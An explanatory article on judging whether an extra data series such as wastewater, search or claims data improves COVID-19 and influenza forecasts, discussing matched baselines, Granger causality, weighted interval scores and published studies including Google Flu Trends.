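# Judging Whether Extra Data Improves an Epidemic Forecast

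## Forecasting an epidemic with and without an extra data series

Epidemic forecasts predict how many people an infectious disease will make ill, send to hospital or kill, usually one to four weeks ahead. Most start from past values of the count being predicted, because last month's hospital admissions, for example, are a fair guide to next week's. Many forecasters add a second data series, such as web searches for symptoms, medical insurance claims or the amount of virus in wastewater, hoping it will rise and fall before the count does. Forecasters who have tested whether the second series improves forecasts have reached different conclusions.

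A state health agency that has weekly numbers for both COVID-19 hospital admissions and virus in wastewater has to decide whether to include the wastewater data in its forecast. Virginia had both series between October 2021 and December 2023, the period that *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) covers. The wastewater came from 36 treatment plants that served about half the state's population. Thirteen of the plants were sampled twice a week and the rest once. Wastewater data are attractive because infected people shed virus whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor, but the measurements are noisy and sometimes arrived a week or two late.

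The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three from teams across the country. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, all the teams' models use past admissions, and some add other data such as wastewater. Such forecasts have helped hospitals plan staffing and schedule elective procedures.

The target series is the quantity to be forecast, here weekly admissions, and the auxiliary series is the extra data, here the wastewater signal. The forecast date is the day the agency makes its forecast, and the horizon is how far ahead of that day the predicted value lies. A model learns from a training window, a stretch of past data, and the tester scores its forecasts over an evaluation window, which usually spans many forecast dates. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19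 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions at horizons of 7 to 21 days. Their training window was the latest 21 days, and their evaluation window ran from 9 June to 31 December 2020.

### Two models that differ in one thing

The persistence baseline is the simplest forecast worth having. It repeats the last observed value at every horizon, so if 100 people entered hospital last week, it predicts 100 admissions for each of the next four weeks. A model that cannot beat this baseline is not much use. But a model that includes wastewater data could beat it easily even if the wastewater data added nothing, since past admissions alone may be enough.

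So the tester needs a better opponent, the autoregressive baseline, which predicts the target series from several of its own past values. Write $y_t$ for admissions in week $t$ and $h$ for the horizon in weeks:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_{h,0}\,y_t + \beta_{h,1}\,y_{t-1} + \beta_{h,2}\,y_{t-2}$$

The augmented model adds the same three weeks of the auxiliary series, $x$:

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = \alpha_h + \beta_{h,0}\,y_t + \beta_{h,1}\,y_{t-1} + \beta_{h,2}\,y_{t-2} + \gamma_{h,0}\,x_t + \gamma_{h,1}\,x_{t-1} + \gamma_{h,2}\,x_{t-2}$$

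These are weekly, single-number versions of the equations that McDonald and colleagues used. They fitted such a pair for each of seven quantiles (a quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability), which gives prediction intervals as well as a central estimate. If every $\gamma$ is zero, the second equation becomes the first. Each model estimates its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values, but the two must share the same model type, lags of $y$, training window, forecast dates and fitting method, so that any difference in error comes from the auxiliary series. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026) held the same things fixed in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, where they tested search data with a machine-learning model instead of a linear one.

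In Virginia, Adiga and colleagues counted how often the outcome fell inside the 95% prediction interval of a four-week-ahead forecast during surges in admissions. For ARIMA, a standard family of autoregressive models, it did so in 72 of 167 forecasts (43.1%). The count was 73 (43.7%) for ARIMA with smoothed wastewater data added, and 110 (65.9%) for a vector autoregression, which forecasts admissions and wastewater jointly.

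The study's headline improvement of about 20 percentage points is the gap between the vector autoregression and the other two. That gap mixes two changes, because the vector autoregression has wastewater in it and is also a different kind of model, with its number of lags fixed at two where an automatic search chose ARIMA's. To isolate the wastewater, one would compare the vector autoregression with its own admissions equation after deleting the wastewater terms. Some of the 20 points may well belong to the wastewater, but nobody can read off from these three figures how many. (Coverage is also a weak measure by itself, since a forecaster can always raise it by widening the intervals.)

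Even when the two models are carefully matched, the augmented one has more coefficients. Extra inputs, even meaningless ones, can sometimes make a fitted model more stable. McDonald and colleagues checked for this by replacing each auxiliary series with random draws from its own history and repeating the analysis. The fake series gave essentially no improvement, so the gains from the real series depended on the data they contained.

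### Granger's criterion, and why correlation does not meet it

The economist Clive Granger gave this comparison its classic form. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed that one series causes another if all available information predicts the second better than the same information with the first series taken out. Nobody has all available information, so he narrowed the definition to a stated set of series. With only two in the set, $x$ causes $y$ if

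$$\sigma^2(y \mid \text{past } y,\ \text{past } x) < \sigma^2(y \mid \text{past } y)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error that the best possible predictor makes.

"Causes" is a strong word for this, and Granger warned that a third series driving both could produce the result spuriously. In an epidemic, infections are an obvious candidate, since they lead both to virus in the sewers and to patients in hospital. That matters to someone who wants to know why admissions rise, but a forecaster needs only the inequality to hold. Granger also remarked that the relation may change over time when the series themselves change character, but he didn't pursue this because it led away from testable definitions. Part of the present disagreement is about that case.

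The inequality applies to the best possible predictor, which never gets worse with more information because it can ignore whatever is useless. In a real model, an informative auxiliary series can still make the forecast worse, because errors in estimating the $\gamma$ values can add more forecast error than the information removes. The augmented equation above has seven coefficients, and an agency with one region and a 12-week training window must estimate them from fewer than a dozen usable observations.

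Fit to the training data cannot show whether an extra data series improves a forecast, because adding terms to a least-squares regression never worsens the fit. For this kind of reason, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, argued that the test should use forecasts of data outside the sample used for fitting. They tested whether advertising drives consumer spending. Advertising tends to rise and fall with the business cycle, so a correlation was easy to find, but they could not reject the hypothesis that advertising does not cause consumption. They found some evidence that consumption may cause advertising.

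Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, compared national wastewater and hospitalisation figures from June 2022 to the end of 2023. The rank correlation between them (Spearman's coefficient, which measures how closely two series agree in order) was 0.81. It rose to 0.86 when the researchers compared wastewater with hospitalisations eight days later. However, the ARIMA model's seven-day forecasts were off by 4.76% on average without wastewater and 5.42% with it. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that wastewater made the forecasts worse, but decent evidence that a strong correlation with later hospitalisations does not guarantee a better forecast.

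An auxiliary series can run ahead of admissions and correlate closely with them without improving the forecast. Suppose somebody publishes the autoregressive baseline's prediction of next week's admissions every week, and the agency adds it to its model as an auxiliary series. The series would run a week ahead of admissions and correlate with them about as closely as any linear combination of the same past values can. It would add nothing to the forecast, because the model already contains every number used to compute it. Wastewater data are not that redundant, but Radermacher and colleagues offer this kind of redundancy as one possible explanation for their result, alongside overfitting and the changing number of treatment plants.

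Two series can also correlate because they share a trend, a season or an outside driver, as Velichko and Mahmoud point out. With search data, cases can influence searches, because rising case counts bring news coverage, which leads people to search. Choosing the best lag does not remove any of these effects. The extra series $x$ is useful if it improves a forecast that already uses past $y$, and a correlation between $x$ and $y$ doesn't take past $y$ into account.

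### Scoring the forecasts

The natural score for a single-number forecast is the absolute error, $|y - \hat{y}|$. If the model predicts 100 admissions and 120 occur, the error is 20.

Agencies usually want intervals as well, and for those the standard score is the weighted interval score (WIS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set it out for COVID-19 forecasts. It starts from the score of one interval, running from $l$ to $u$, that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$:

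$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,(\text{distance by which } y \text{ falls outside the interval})$$

A wide interval costs something even when it is right. A miss costs more the further away the outcome lies, and more again if the forecaster claimed high confidence. The WIS combines $K$ such intervals with the error of the median forecast, $m$:

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+\frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

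A lower weighted interval score (WIS) is better, and the score has the same units as the target series. For a single-number forecast, the WIS equals the absolute error.

In an invented example with two intervals, the baseline forecasts a median of 100 admissions, a 50% interval of 90 to 110 and a 90% interval of 75 to 130. The outcome is 120. The median term is half the distance between the median and the outcome, or 10. The 50% interval is 20 wide and the outcome is 10 above it, so it scores 20 + 4 × 10 = 60, which is multiplied by its weight of 0.25 to give 15. The 90% interval contains the outcome, so it scores its width of 55, which is multiplied by its weight of 0.05 to give 2.75. The total is 27.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 11.1.

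Now let the augmented model issue the same forecast shifted up by 8 admissions. Its WIS is 6.3. The loss difference is the baseline's score minus the augmented model's, here 4.8, and a positive value favours the extra data. Suppose both models repeat their forecasts the next week and the outcome is 100:

| Outcome | Baseline WIS | Augmented WIS | Loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 11.1 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
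| 100 | 3.1 | 4.7 | −1.6 |
| Average | 7.1 | 5.5 | 1.6 |

The relative score is a model's average score divided by a baseline's, here 5.5 / 7.1, or about 0.77. A model with a relative score below 1 beats the baseline. A reader who saw only the 0.77 would conclude that wastewater data cuts the error by almost a quarter, and would not know that adding the data made one of the two forecasts worse.

The meaning of a relative score also depends on which baseline's score is the denominator. Adiga and colleagues divide by the score of ARIMA, whereas McDonald and colleagues divide by the score of a persistence baseline. With a persistence baseline, a relative score of 0.85 for the augmented model isn't evidence that the auxiliary series helps unless we also know the autoregressive baseline's relative score, which might be 0.85 too.

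### Running the comparison through time

A single forecast proves very little, so testers replay history one forecast date at a time:

1. Pick a forecast date and assemble the data as they stood on that day, before any later corrections (vintage data).
2. Fit the baseline and the augmented model on the same training window. For a four-week horizon, the newest usable training example pairs inputs from four weeks ago with the latest admissions, because nobody yet knows the outcomes of more recent inputs.
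3. Forecast every horizon with both models.
4. Move the forecast date forward, refit both models and forecast again, until the evaluation window ends.
5. Score each forecast against what happened, take the loss differences and average them separately for each horizon.

Bracher and colleagues recommend looking at horizons separately because scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate a pooled average.

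In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of the routine, though with wastewater as the target series and no auxiliary series. Starting on 5 March 2022, they fitted each model to the latest ten weeks, forecast one to four weeks ahead, then moved on a week and refitted, for 133 weekly forecasts. Ashley and colleagues mentioned refitting at every step in a 1980 footnote, as an alternative that needed more computation than their own method. McDonald and colleagues refitted every day.

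Refitting lets the coefficients follow an epidemic whose variants, immunity and testing habits keep changing. A short training window adapts faster than a long one but leaves less data to learn from. McDonald and colleagues got 6,426 training examples for each fit from a 21-day window by pooling all 306 regions, which a single state agency cannot do.

Forecasters draw three different conclusions from such comparisons. Some, including McDonald and colleagues, think auxiliary series bring small but real gains on average. Others think a strong baseline built on the target series alone leaves little for extra data to add, a view the German results support. Still others think the gains come only in certain periods, such as the surges in which Adiga and colleagues saw their largest improvements.

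## The view that extra data gives small but real gains on average

Forecasters who hold this view expect extra data to help a little. McDonald and colleagues, who studied the United States in the second half of 2020, firmly conclude that it improves forecasts, and they call the gains "nontrivial and consistent across modes of analysis, but modest". None of the series they tested made a hard forecasting problem easy, and they doubt that more sophisticated models would change that conclusion. Their study is still the fullest case for the view because they compared two models that differed only in their data, then tested in several ways whether the result held up.

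### Five extra series in 306 regions

The 306 hospital referral regions are groups of neighbouring counties whose residents mostly use the same hospitals. The smallest has about 125,000 people, and the one containing Los Angeles has more than 10 million. McDonald and colleagues forecast the case rate, meaning new daily cases per 100,000 people averaged over the past seven days. They chose cases over admissions because their auxiliary series measure events early in an illness, such as noticing a symptom or visiting a doctor, which happen closer in time to a positive test than to a hospital admission.

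McDonald and colleagues used a matched pair of equations with three weekly lags and a 21-day training window, and tested one auxiliary series at a time. They fitted both equations with one set of coefficients for the whole country, using quantile regression, which minimises the same loss that the weighted interval score (WIS) measures. They left out refinements such as holiday adjustments, nonlinear terms and region-specific effects because they wanted to measure the value of the data rather than build the best forecaster.

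They also predicted hotspots, which are regions where cases grow by at least 25% in a week. About 27% of region-days met this definition. For this task, the models used logistic regression to turn weekly percentage changes into a probability.

The score for hotspots is the area under the curve (AUC). Users of these probabilities must choose a cut-off above which to raise an alarm, and a lower cut-off catches more hotspots but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of hotspots caught against the share of other regions wrongly flagged, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen hotspot above a randomly chosen non-hotspot, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

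### The size of the gains

At best, the models' average weighted interval score (WIS) was about 20% better than the persistence baseline's, and the advantage narrowed to about 10% at the longest horizons. Most of this improvement came from past cases alone. In *Supplementary Information for Can Auxiliary Indicators Improve COVID-19 Forecasting and Hotspot Prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues plot the autoregressive model, which uses only past cases, at roughly 0.86 to 0.90 of the persistence baseline's score. Even the best auxiliary series therefore added only a few percentage points.

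The table gives the result for each series. The last two columns are p-values from a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the average difference in loss is larger than chance would produce, allowing for correlation between successive forecast dates. A small p-value is evidence that the extra series improves the forecast.

| Auxiliary series | What it measures | Gain over the autoregressive baseline | p, ordinary mean | p, geometric mean |
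|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed-COVID claims | Share of outpatient visits with confirmed COVID-19, from claims handled by Change Healthcare | Among the two largest at short horizons | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| Symptom claims, Change Healthcare | Share of outpatient visits mainly about COVID-like symptoms | Almost none | 0.177 | 0.072 |
| Symptom claims, other providers | The same share, from other health systems | Among the two largest at short horizons | 0.092 | 0.032 |
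| Survey | Estimated share of people who know someone sick nearby, from a survey of Facebook users | Largest at long horizons | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Searches | Google searches for loss of smell or taste | Moderate | 0.103 | 0.026 |

On the ordinary mean, the study's main measure, only the survey series passes the test at the usual 5% level. Four of the five series pass on the geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very large errors. The supplement's text lists only three failures among the ten tests, but five of the p-values exceed 0.05. McDonald and colleagues are wary of such tests because the assumptions behind them certainly fail in an epidemic. They put more trust in the gains recurring across different ways of dividing the results.

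The Change Healthcare symptom series barely improved the case forecasts, unlike the symptom series from other providers, which measures the same thing. McDonald and colleagues attribute this to late corrections to the claims, which made the series volatile and produced a small number of very bad forecasts. In the hotspot task, where a single extreme input does less damage, the series did nearly as well as the best ones, which were the other two claims series. All the hotspot models were still weak in absolute terms, and none reached an AUC of 0.7 at any horizon.

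In both tasks, the gains generally shrank as the horizon grew. In forecasting, the survey series was the exception and still gave a clear improvement at 21 days.

In most regions, the extra series cut the error by 2.5% to 10% compared with the autoregressive baseline. In a few regions they increased it substantially, and McDonald and colleagues found no pattern in where that happened. Different series helped in different places, so a model that carefully combined all five might do considerably better than a model using any one of them.

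These are averages over almost seven months, and they hide large differences between rising, flat and falling phases.

### What the noise control rules out

Adding meaningless inputs to a forecasting model can pull the coefficients on past cases towards zero, which makes the forecasts swing less from day to day. Statisticians call this effect implicit regularisation. When extra data improves a forecast by only a few per cent, there is a serious risk that the gain comes from this effect rather than from information in the data.

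To rule it out, McDonald and colleagues made a placebo for each real series from random draws. For every region and date in the training data, they kept the three past case rates but replaced the three values of the auxiliary series with the three from a single randomly chosen region and date. The placebo therefore had realistic values and week-to-week movement but no connection to the original region and date, and the model had exactly as many coefficients as before.

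The gain disappeared with it in both case forecasting and hotspot prediction. McDonald and colleagues also tried shrinking the coefficients directly with a standard penalty on their size, but this did not generally help either. The baseline was already fairly stable because it had thousands of training examples and at most six inputs.

So the auxiliary series contain useful information, but the control cannot show what kind. Since the models have no region-specific terms, a series that tended to be higher in some regions could help by standing in for lasting regional differences, even if its changes over time were useless. The control shuffles regions and dates together, which destroys both kinds of information. A stricter placebo would shuffle only the dates within each region.

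The control also doesn't separate early warning from a second measurement of current infections. A series that rises at the same time as infections gives no early warning, but it can still improve a forecast if the case counts are noisy.

### Why the gains fade in larger populations

McDonald and colleagues repeated the forecasting task for whole states to compare their models with those in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the public collection of forecasts that CDC relied on. The autoregressive baseline performed well against the Hub's top models, and at short horizons it beat the Hub's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many teams. The regional gains were therefore improvements over a strong baseline.

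But at state level most of those gains disappeared. The autoregressive baseline ranked in the middle of the augmented models, and only the model with search data clearly improved on it at every horizon. The search result deserves some caution because searches were the only series that McDonald and colleagues gave the models without its real delay, which was at least a week throughout 2020.

Their explanation is that chance and patchy reporting make case counts noisy in a small region. A second series with independent errors helps the model average out some of that noise. A state has larger counts and proportionally less noise, so its past cases already give a clear signal.

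Suppose a region has 100 weekly cases and a state has 10,000. If the only noise were the randomness of counting, the error would be about 10% for the region and about 1% for the state. Averaging two independent, equally noisy measurements would cut each error by about 30%, to 7% and 0.7%. A forecaster would notice the improvement for the region, but the improvement for the state would hardly matter next to the other sources of error in a three-week forecast.

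McDonald and colleagues offer this explanation as plausible but did not test it directly. It fits their finding that gains are largest at short horizons, where a good estimate of the present helps most. It also suggests that an agency forecasting for one large population should expect a smaller gain than the main result, at least from a linear model like theirs.

### Newer tests of an extra input

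In the closest recent counterpart, *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* (2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues forecast daily incidence 1 to 14 days ahead, fitting six kinds of model with and without extra data. They developed the models on data from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. The main extra data was the number of people buying prescription antivirals through an online platform. A second version added searches, temperature and nitrogen dioxide.

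Without extra data, the best model's typical error (root mean squared error) averaged 0.248 cases per 100,000 people. With extra data the best figure was 0.240, an improvement of about 3%. Because Yang and colleagues ran each model both ways, the comparison does isolate the data, and what it reveals is uneven. Extra inputs generally worsened three of the six models. The model that gained most from all four series lost most of its improvement when the researchers removed nitrogen dioxide, which had only a marginal statistical link to influenza in the development period. With only one test year, that gain looks fragile.​

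Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting*, report a larger gain. Their extra data for each US state was the hospitalisation rate in other states, weighted by how many Facebook friendships link each of them to that state. They trained identical neural networks with and without this data and made ten weekly forecasts during the Omicron wave of 2021–22. Adding it cut the mean absolute error over 28 days from 78.67 to 65.70 daily admissions per state, about 16%.

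This comparison also isolates the effect of the data, though it covers only ten forecast dates in one wave. When Wang and colleagues also added a matching series built from cases, the error rose to 127.25, almost as high as the persistence baseline's 132.28. They suggest that home testing and the milder variant had changed the relation between recorded cases and admissions.

### Meaningful links against random ones

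Tian and Srivastava (2025), in *TRENDGNN*, used a different kind of placebo. They took 26 signals in each of 26 US states from the survey that supplied one of McDonald and colleagues' series. The signals cover symptoms, behaviour, vaccination and beliefs, so most of the forecast targets are survey answers and none is an official case count. Their model is a graph neural network, in which the forecast for each signal draws on the signals linked to it. In one version, they linked each signal to the five with the most similar recent trends. In another, they chose a similar number of links at random.

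The table shows the mean absolute error, averaged over the four categories of signal, after rescaling every signal to run from 0 to 1.

| Horizon | Persistence | ARIMA | Random links | Trend-based links | Reduction, random to trend-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.0872 | 0.0837 | 0.0880 | 0.0871 | 1.0% |
| 2 weeks | 0.1166 | 0.1105 | 0.1084 | 0.1046 | 3.5% |
| 3 weeks | 0.1338 | 0.1295 | 0.1162 | 0.1113 | 4.2% |
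| 4 weeks | 0.1490 | 0.1459 | 0.1219 | 0.1165 | 4.4% |

At four weeks, the network with trend-based links beats ARIMA by 20%, and the network with random links beats it by 16%. The choice of auxiliary signals therefore accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the gain.

Comparing random with trend-based links isolates the effect of which data is chosen, since the network is the same. It does not measure the total value of the extra data, because even a randomly linked signal is real data from the same state and week. McDonald and colleagues' placebo contained no such information. Measuring the total value would require running the same network with no links.

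In this table the gains grow with the horizon, whereas in McDonald and colleagues' study they shrink. Yang and colleagues also found larger gains further ahead. They argue that recent incidence already contains most of the information needed to forecast the next day, and that other information matters more as that signal weakens. But part of their pattern probably comes from the study design, because they lagged every auxiliary series by 14 days from the day being predicted. A one-day forecast therefore used prescriptions that were 13 days old, while a 14-day forecast used current ones.

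The two patterns need not conflict. An auxiliary series that mainly reduces noise in the counts should help most at short horizons, while one that carries information about the coming weeks should help most at longer horizons. This explanation is a guess, because none of these studies separates the two effects.

### Splitting cases by variant

Genetic data may give advance information, because a new variant can spread while total cases are still falling. Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Synthetic and Genetic Data to Improve Epidemic Forecasting*, used about 4.5 million virus sequences to split each US state's weekly COVID-19 cases by variant. If a state had 1,000 cases and 30% of its sequenced samples belonged to one variant, they assigned 300 cases to that variant. They forecast each variant separately, one to four weeks ahead, and added up the results. The evaluation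 covered June 2020 to December 2022.

They ran four neural networks, each fitted to different training data, on both total cases and the variant series. The variant version had lower mean absolute error and lower WIS in all four pairs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the differences all excluded zero. Most of the advantage came near peaks and during declines. At the Omicron peak in New Mexico, for example, the total-case forecasts stayed flat or dipped mildly, while the variant forecasts correctly dropped steeply. The total-case versions tended to do slightly better on absolute error in rising phases.

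This comparison only partly separates the effect of the data from the effect of the model. Both versions in each pair use the same fitted network, with identical coefficients, which is not true even of McDonald and colleagues' design. But their forecasting procedures differ, because one predicts a single series and the other predicts several and sums them. Splitting the cases by made-up shares would show whether the splitting itself helps.

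Relative to a persistence baseline, the eight combinations scored from 0.777 to 0.928 on absolute error and from 0.63 to 0.769 on WIS. The best and worst models also differ in their training data, so the gap between them does not measure the value of genetic data alone. Osthus and colleagues ignored reporting delays, including the time laboratories need to sequence and publish a sample, and they describe the results as a best case.

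### Extra data used only for training

Some of the larger gains in recent work come from using extra data only to train the model, which then forecasts from the target's own past values. The extra data give the model more examples to learn from. An agency hopes for a different benefit when it adds this week's wastewater reading as an input, although papers often describe both as adding data.

Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data*, forecast daily COVID-19 cases in Cyprus for the coming week. They used two types of machine-learning model, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a transformer (a neural network), and trained one version of each on Cypriot data and another on data from many European countries. Both versions received only the last 14 days of Cypriot cases to forecast from.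 The table shows the mean absolute error in cases per day over three test periods. The simple rules repeat the last value, the last week's average or the value from the same weekday.

| Test period | Best simple rule | XGBoost, Cyprus only | XGBoost, all countries | Transformer, Cyprus only | Transformer, all countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 445 | 461 | 361 | 487 | 370 |
| Second | 47 | 53 | 40 | 62 | 43 |
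| Third | 155 | 153 | 116 | 176 | 122 |

The foreign data cut the error by 22% to 31%, far more than anything McDonald and colleagues found. However, the models that used only Cypriot data were a weak baseline. Five of their six results were worse than the best simple rule, and the sixth was barely better. Much of the gain may have come from helping models that had too few examples.

The comparison separates the effect of the data from that of the model type, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data's content from that of its quantity. Komodromos and colleagues trained the models with only those countries whose cases had correlated with Cyprus's, and then with only those whose cases had not. In the first test period, XGBoost's error was 352 with the correlated group, 423 with the uncorrelated group, and 461 with Cyprus alone. The transformer did better with the uncorrelated group, at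 372 against 408, though its results varied a lot between runs. Komodromos and colleagues suggest that the uncorrelated countries helped because they made the sample larger and because epidemics can have waves of similar shape even when the waves arrive at different times.

Osthus and colleagues examined the effect of data quantity further by training networks on historical data from other respiratory diseases, on simulated epidemics, or on both, but not on COVID-19 data. Networks trained on simulated data did better than those trained on historical data, and those trained on both did best. Since there were about four times as many simulated examples as historical ones, the researchers retrained the networks on equal amounts. Accuracy levelled off at around a million examples, and most of the differences between the sources remained. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell simulated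 series from historical ones and applied it to the COVID-19 data. It labelled more than 90% of the COVID-19 examples as simulated, which suggests that the simulations resembled COVID-19 more closely than the historical data did.

Influenza forecasters have found similar benefits. Flusion, the top model in CDC's 2023/24 influenza challenge, had only a short record of hospital admissions, so its developers also trained it on two influenza series with longer histories. *Flusion* (2024) attributes the model's success mainly to joint training on several series and many locations. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, found that training first on another series helped most with forecasts three to four weeks ahead, especially when that series also measured influenza. Adding hospitalisation data as an input instead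 improved forecasts only in some settings.

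## The view that a strong baseline leaves little for extra data to add

Sceptics accept that web searches and wastewater carry information about an epidemic, but argue that past values of the target series already contain most of it. They also argue that many published gains look large only because the researchers compared their model with a weak baseline. Even in the study by McDonald and colleagues, who conclude in favour of extra data, most of the improvement over the persistence baseline came from past cases alone.

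### Google Flu Trends

The best-known case is Google Flu Trends, which Ginsberg and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2009. It used the volume of certain searches to estimate the share of visits to US doctors that were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. CDC publishes the same share from doctors' reports, but its figures typically came about two weeks late, so Google could estimate the current week's share before CDC did. Forecasters call such an estimate of the present a nowcast. To produce one, a model that relies on two-week-old reports has to project the data two weeks forward.

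Google's developers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some were likely to match by chance or because people searched for them more during flu season, and they had to remove searches about high-school basketball. The first version of the model then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern. Google revised the model that year, but from late August 2011 the revised version overestimated influenza in 100 of 108 weeks. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the model's estimate was more than double the CDC's.

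*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared Google's estimates with two alternatives on data from outside the period used to fit the models.

| Estimate based on | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| CDC's earlier reports and the time of year | 0.311 |
| All of these, plus Google's recent errors | 0.232 |

The error of Google's search model was 56% higher than that of a simple model built on old official data. Even three-week-old CDC reports gave a better estimate of current influenza than Google did. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (2014), a follow-up by the same researchers, attributes the errors partly to changes in Google's search engine and partly to the engineers' decision to leave CDC's earlier reports and the season out of the model. Running the simple model alongside Google's would have revealed the problem years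 before newspapers reported it.

However, the last row of the table is evidence against dismissing search data altogether. Adding Google's estimates to the official data reduced the error by 25%, a statistically significant difference. The combination worked because Google's errors persisted from week to week. If the estimate was too high last week, it was probably too high this week, and the combined model could correct for that. This is close to a fair test of the search data, since the recent errors are the differences between two series that the combined model already uses.

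So a series that failed as a replacement for official data was useful as a supplement. Lazer and colleagues nevertheless thought that search data could improve little on CDC's figures, because the simple model was already so good, and that it would be more valuable for small areas that CDC's reports don't cover. The 25% gain they found is some evidence against the first judgement, although part of that gain depended on the two-week delay in the official data.

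### What beating each baseline shows

In an invented example, an augmented model that uses wastewater data has an average error of 90 admissions, and the persistence baseline has an average error of 120. The augmented model's relative score is therefore 0.75, and its developers can truthfully report that it cut the error by a quarter. But an autoregressive baseline fitted to the same admissions has an average error of 88, which gives the augmented model a relative score of 1.02. Past admissions account for the whole improvement over persistence, and adding wastewater data made the forecasts slightly worse.

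The table adds two other baselines that researchers use, also with invented errors.

| Baseline | Baseline's average error | Augmented model's relative score | What a score below 1 shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal: the usual value for that week of the year | 150 | 0.60 | The forecast improves on the calendar |
| Persistence | 120 | 0.75 | The forecast improves on assuming no change |
| A model using reported cases but not past admissions | 106 | 0.85 | Wastewater and past admissions together are better than cases alone |
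| Autoregressive | 88 | 1.02 | Wastewater adds something to past admissions |

Only the last comparison addresses the agency's question, and it is the only one in which the augmented model performs worse than its baseline. A baseline built on another data series can be especially misleading, because that series may be deteriorating. If people start testing at home and stop reporting the results, a model based on reported cases becomes less accurate, and wastewater data seem more valuable even though they haven't changed.

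A seasonal baseline is a poor comparison for forecasts of a new disease, which has no past seasons to average, but it matters more for influenza. If the baseline ignores the time of year, an extra series that rises every winter may get credit for information that the date alone would provide. The remedy is to include the same seasonal terms in the models with and without the extra data.

Some forecasters already publish scores for several baselines. The Delphi research group at Carnegie Mellon University lists CDC's persistence baseline, a "climate" baseline and an autoregressive model called AR2 among the influenza forecasts scored on its *Recent scores* page (2026). Readers can therefore compare an elaborate model with a simple autoregression as well as with a forecast of no change.

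An autoregressive baseline is not always strong, though. Thivierge, Rumack and Townes (2024), in *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?*, forecast influenza-like illness in each US state two weeks ahead, over four seasons from 2015 to 2019. Autoregressive models fitted separately to each state beat persistence on average, but one that used the same coefficients for every state did worse than persistence. McDonald and colleagues also used one set of coefficients for the whole country, and their model beat persistence comfortably. The difference may be due to the data, since states report influenza-like illness in ways that are hard to compare. A researcher who chose the influenza model with shared coefficients as a baseline could easily have shown a gain from almost any extra data.

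### Wastewater in New York

Hill, Alazawi and colleagues (2023), in *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations*, report one of the larger gains from wastewater. They used samples from 109 treatment plants in New York State, serving 13.8 million people, to predict COVID-19 admissions ten days ahead. In their summary, they report a 15% improvement over models that used only clinical case data.

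The closest matching figure in Hill and colleagues' results is a 14.63% gain for regions made up of several counties, where the comparison model used test positivity, the share of COVID-19 tests that come back positive. The gain was 11.2% for the whole state, 10.57% for counties and 4.69% for sewersheds, the areas that each drain to one treatment plant. The sewershed figure is hard to interpret because they fitted the model without wastewater data to 3,228 observations and the model with it to only 491.

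Every version of the model, including the one used for comparison, used the seven-day average of admissions on the day of the wastewater sample. Hill and colleagues say they included this average partly to find out how much wastewater adds to the trend in admissions.

A single past value gives the level of admissions but not the trend. The model treats 100 admissions a day the same whether the number is up from 80 or down from 120, whereas an autoregressive baseline with two or three lags can distinguish the two. Some of the improvement credited to wastewater may therefore come from information that one more lag of admissions would have provided. The model also predicts the logarithm of admissions using the logarithms of test positivity and virus concentration but the untransformed value of past admissions, so it cannot exactly reproduce even the persistence forecast. In the statewide model,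 the coefficient on past admissions was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is odd for a quantity that usually changes slowly.

Hill and colleagues partly address this. They found no correlation over time in the model's errors, and adding an autoregressive structure did not improve its fit, so they did not explore such models much further. Comparing forecasts with and without extra lags of admissions would have been a more direct test.

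Their county model for spring 2022 shows how much the benefit of extra data depends on what the comparison model already contains. All four versions of the model included past admissions, vaccination rates and local characteristics such as age and chronic illness. The error measure is the mean absolute scaled error, for which lower is better.

| Further data in the model | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
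| Wastewater | 0.67 |
| Test positivity | 0.57 |
| Both | 0.53 |

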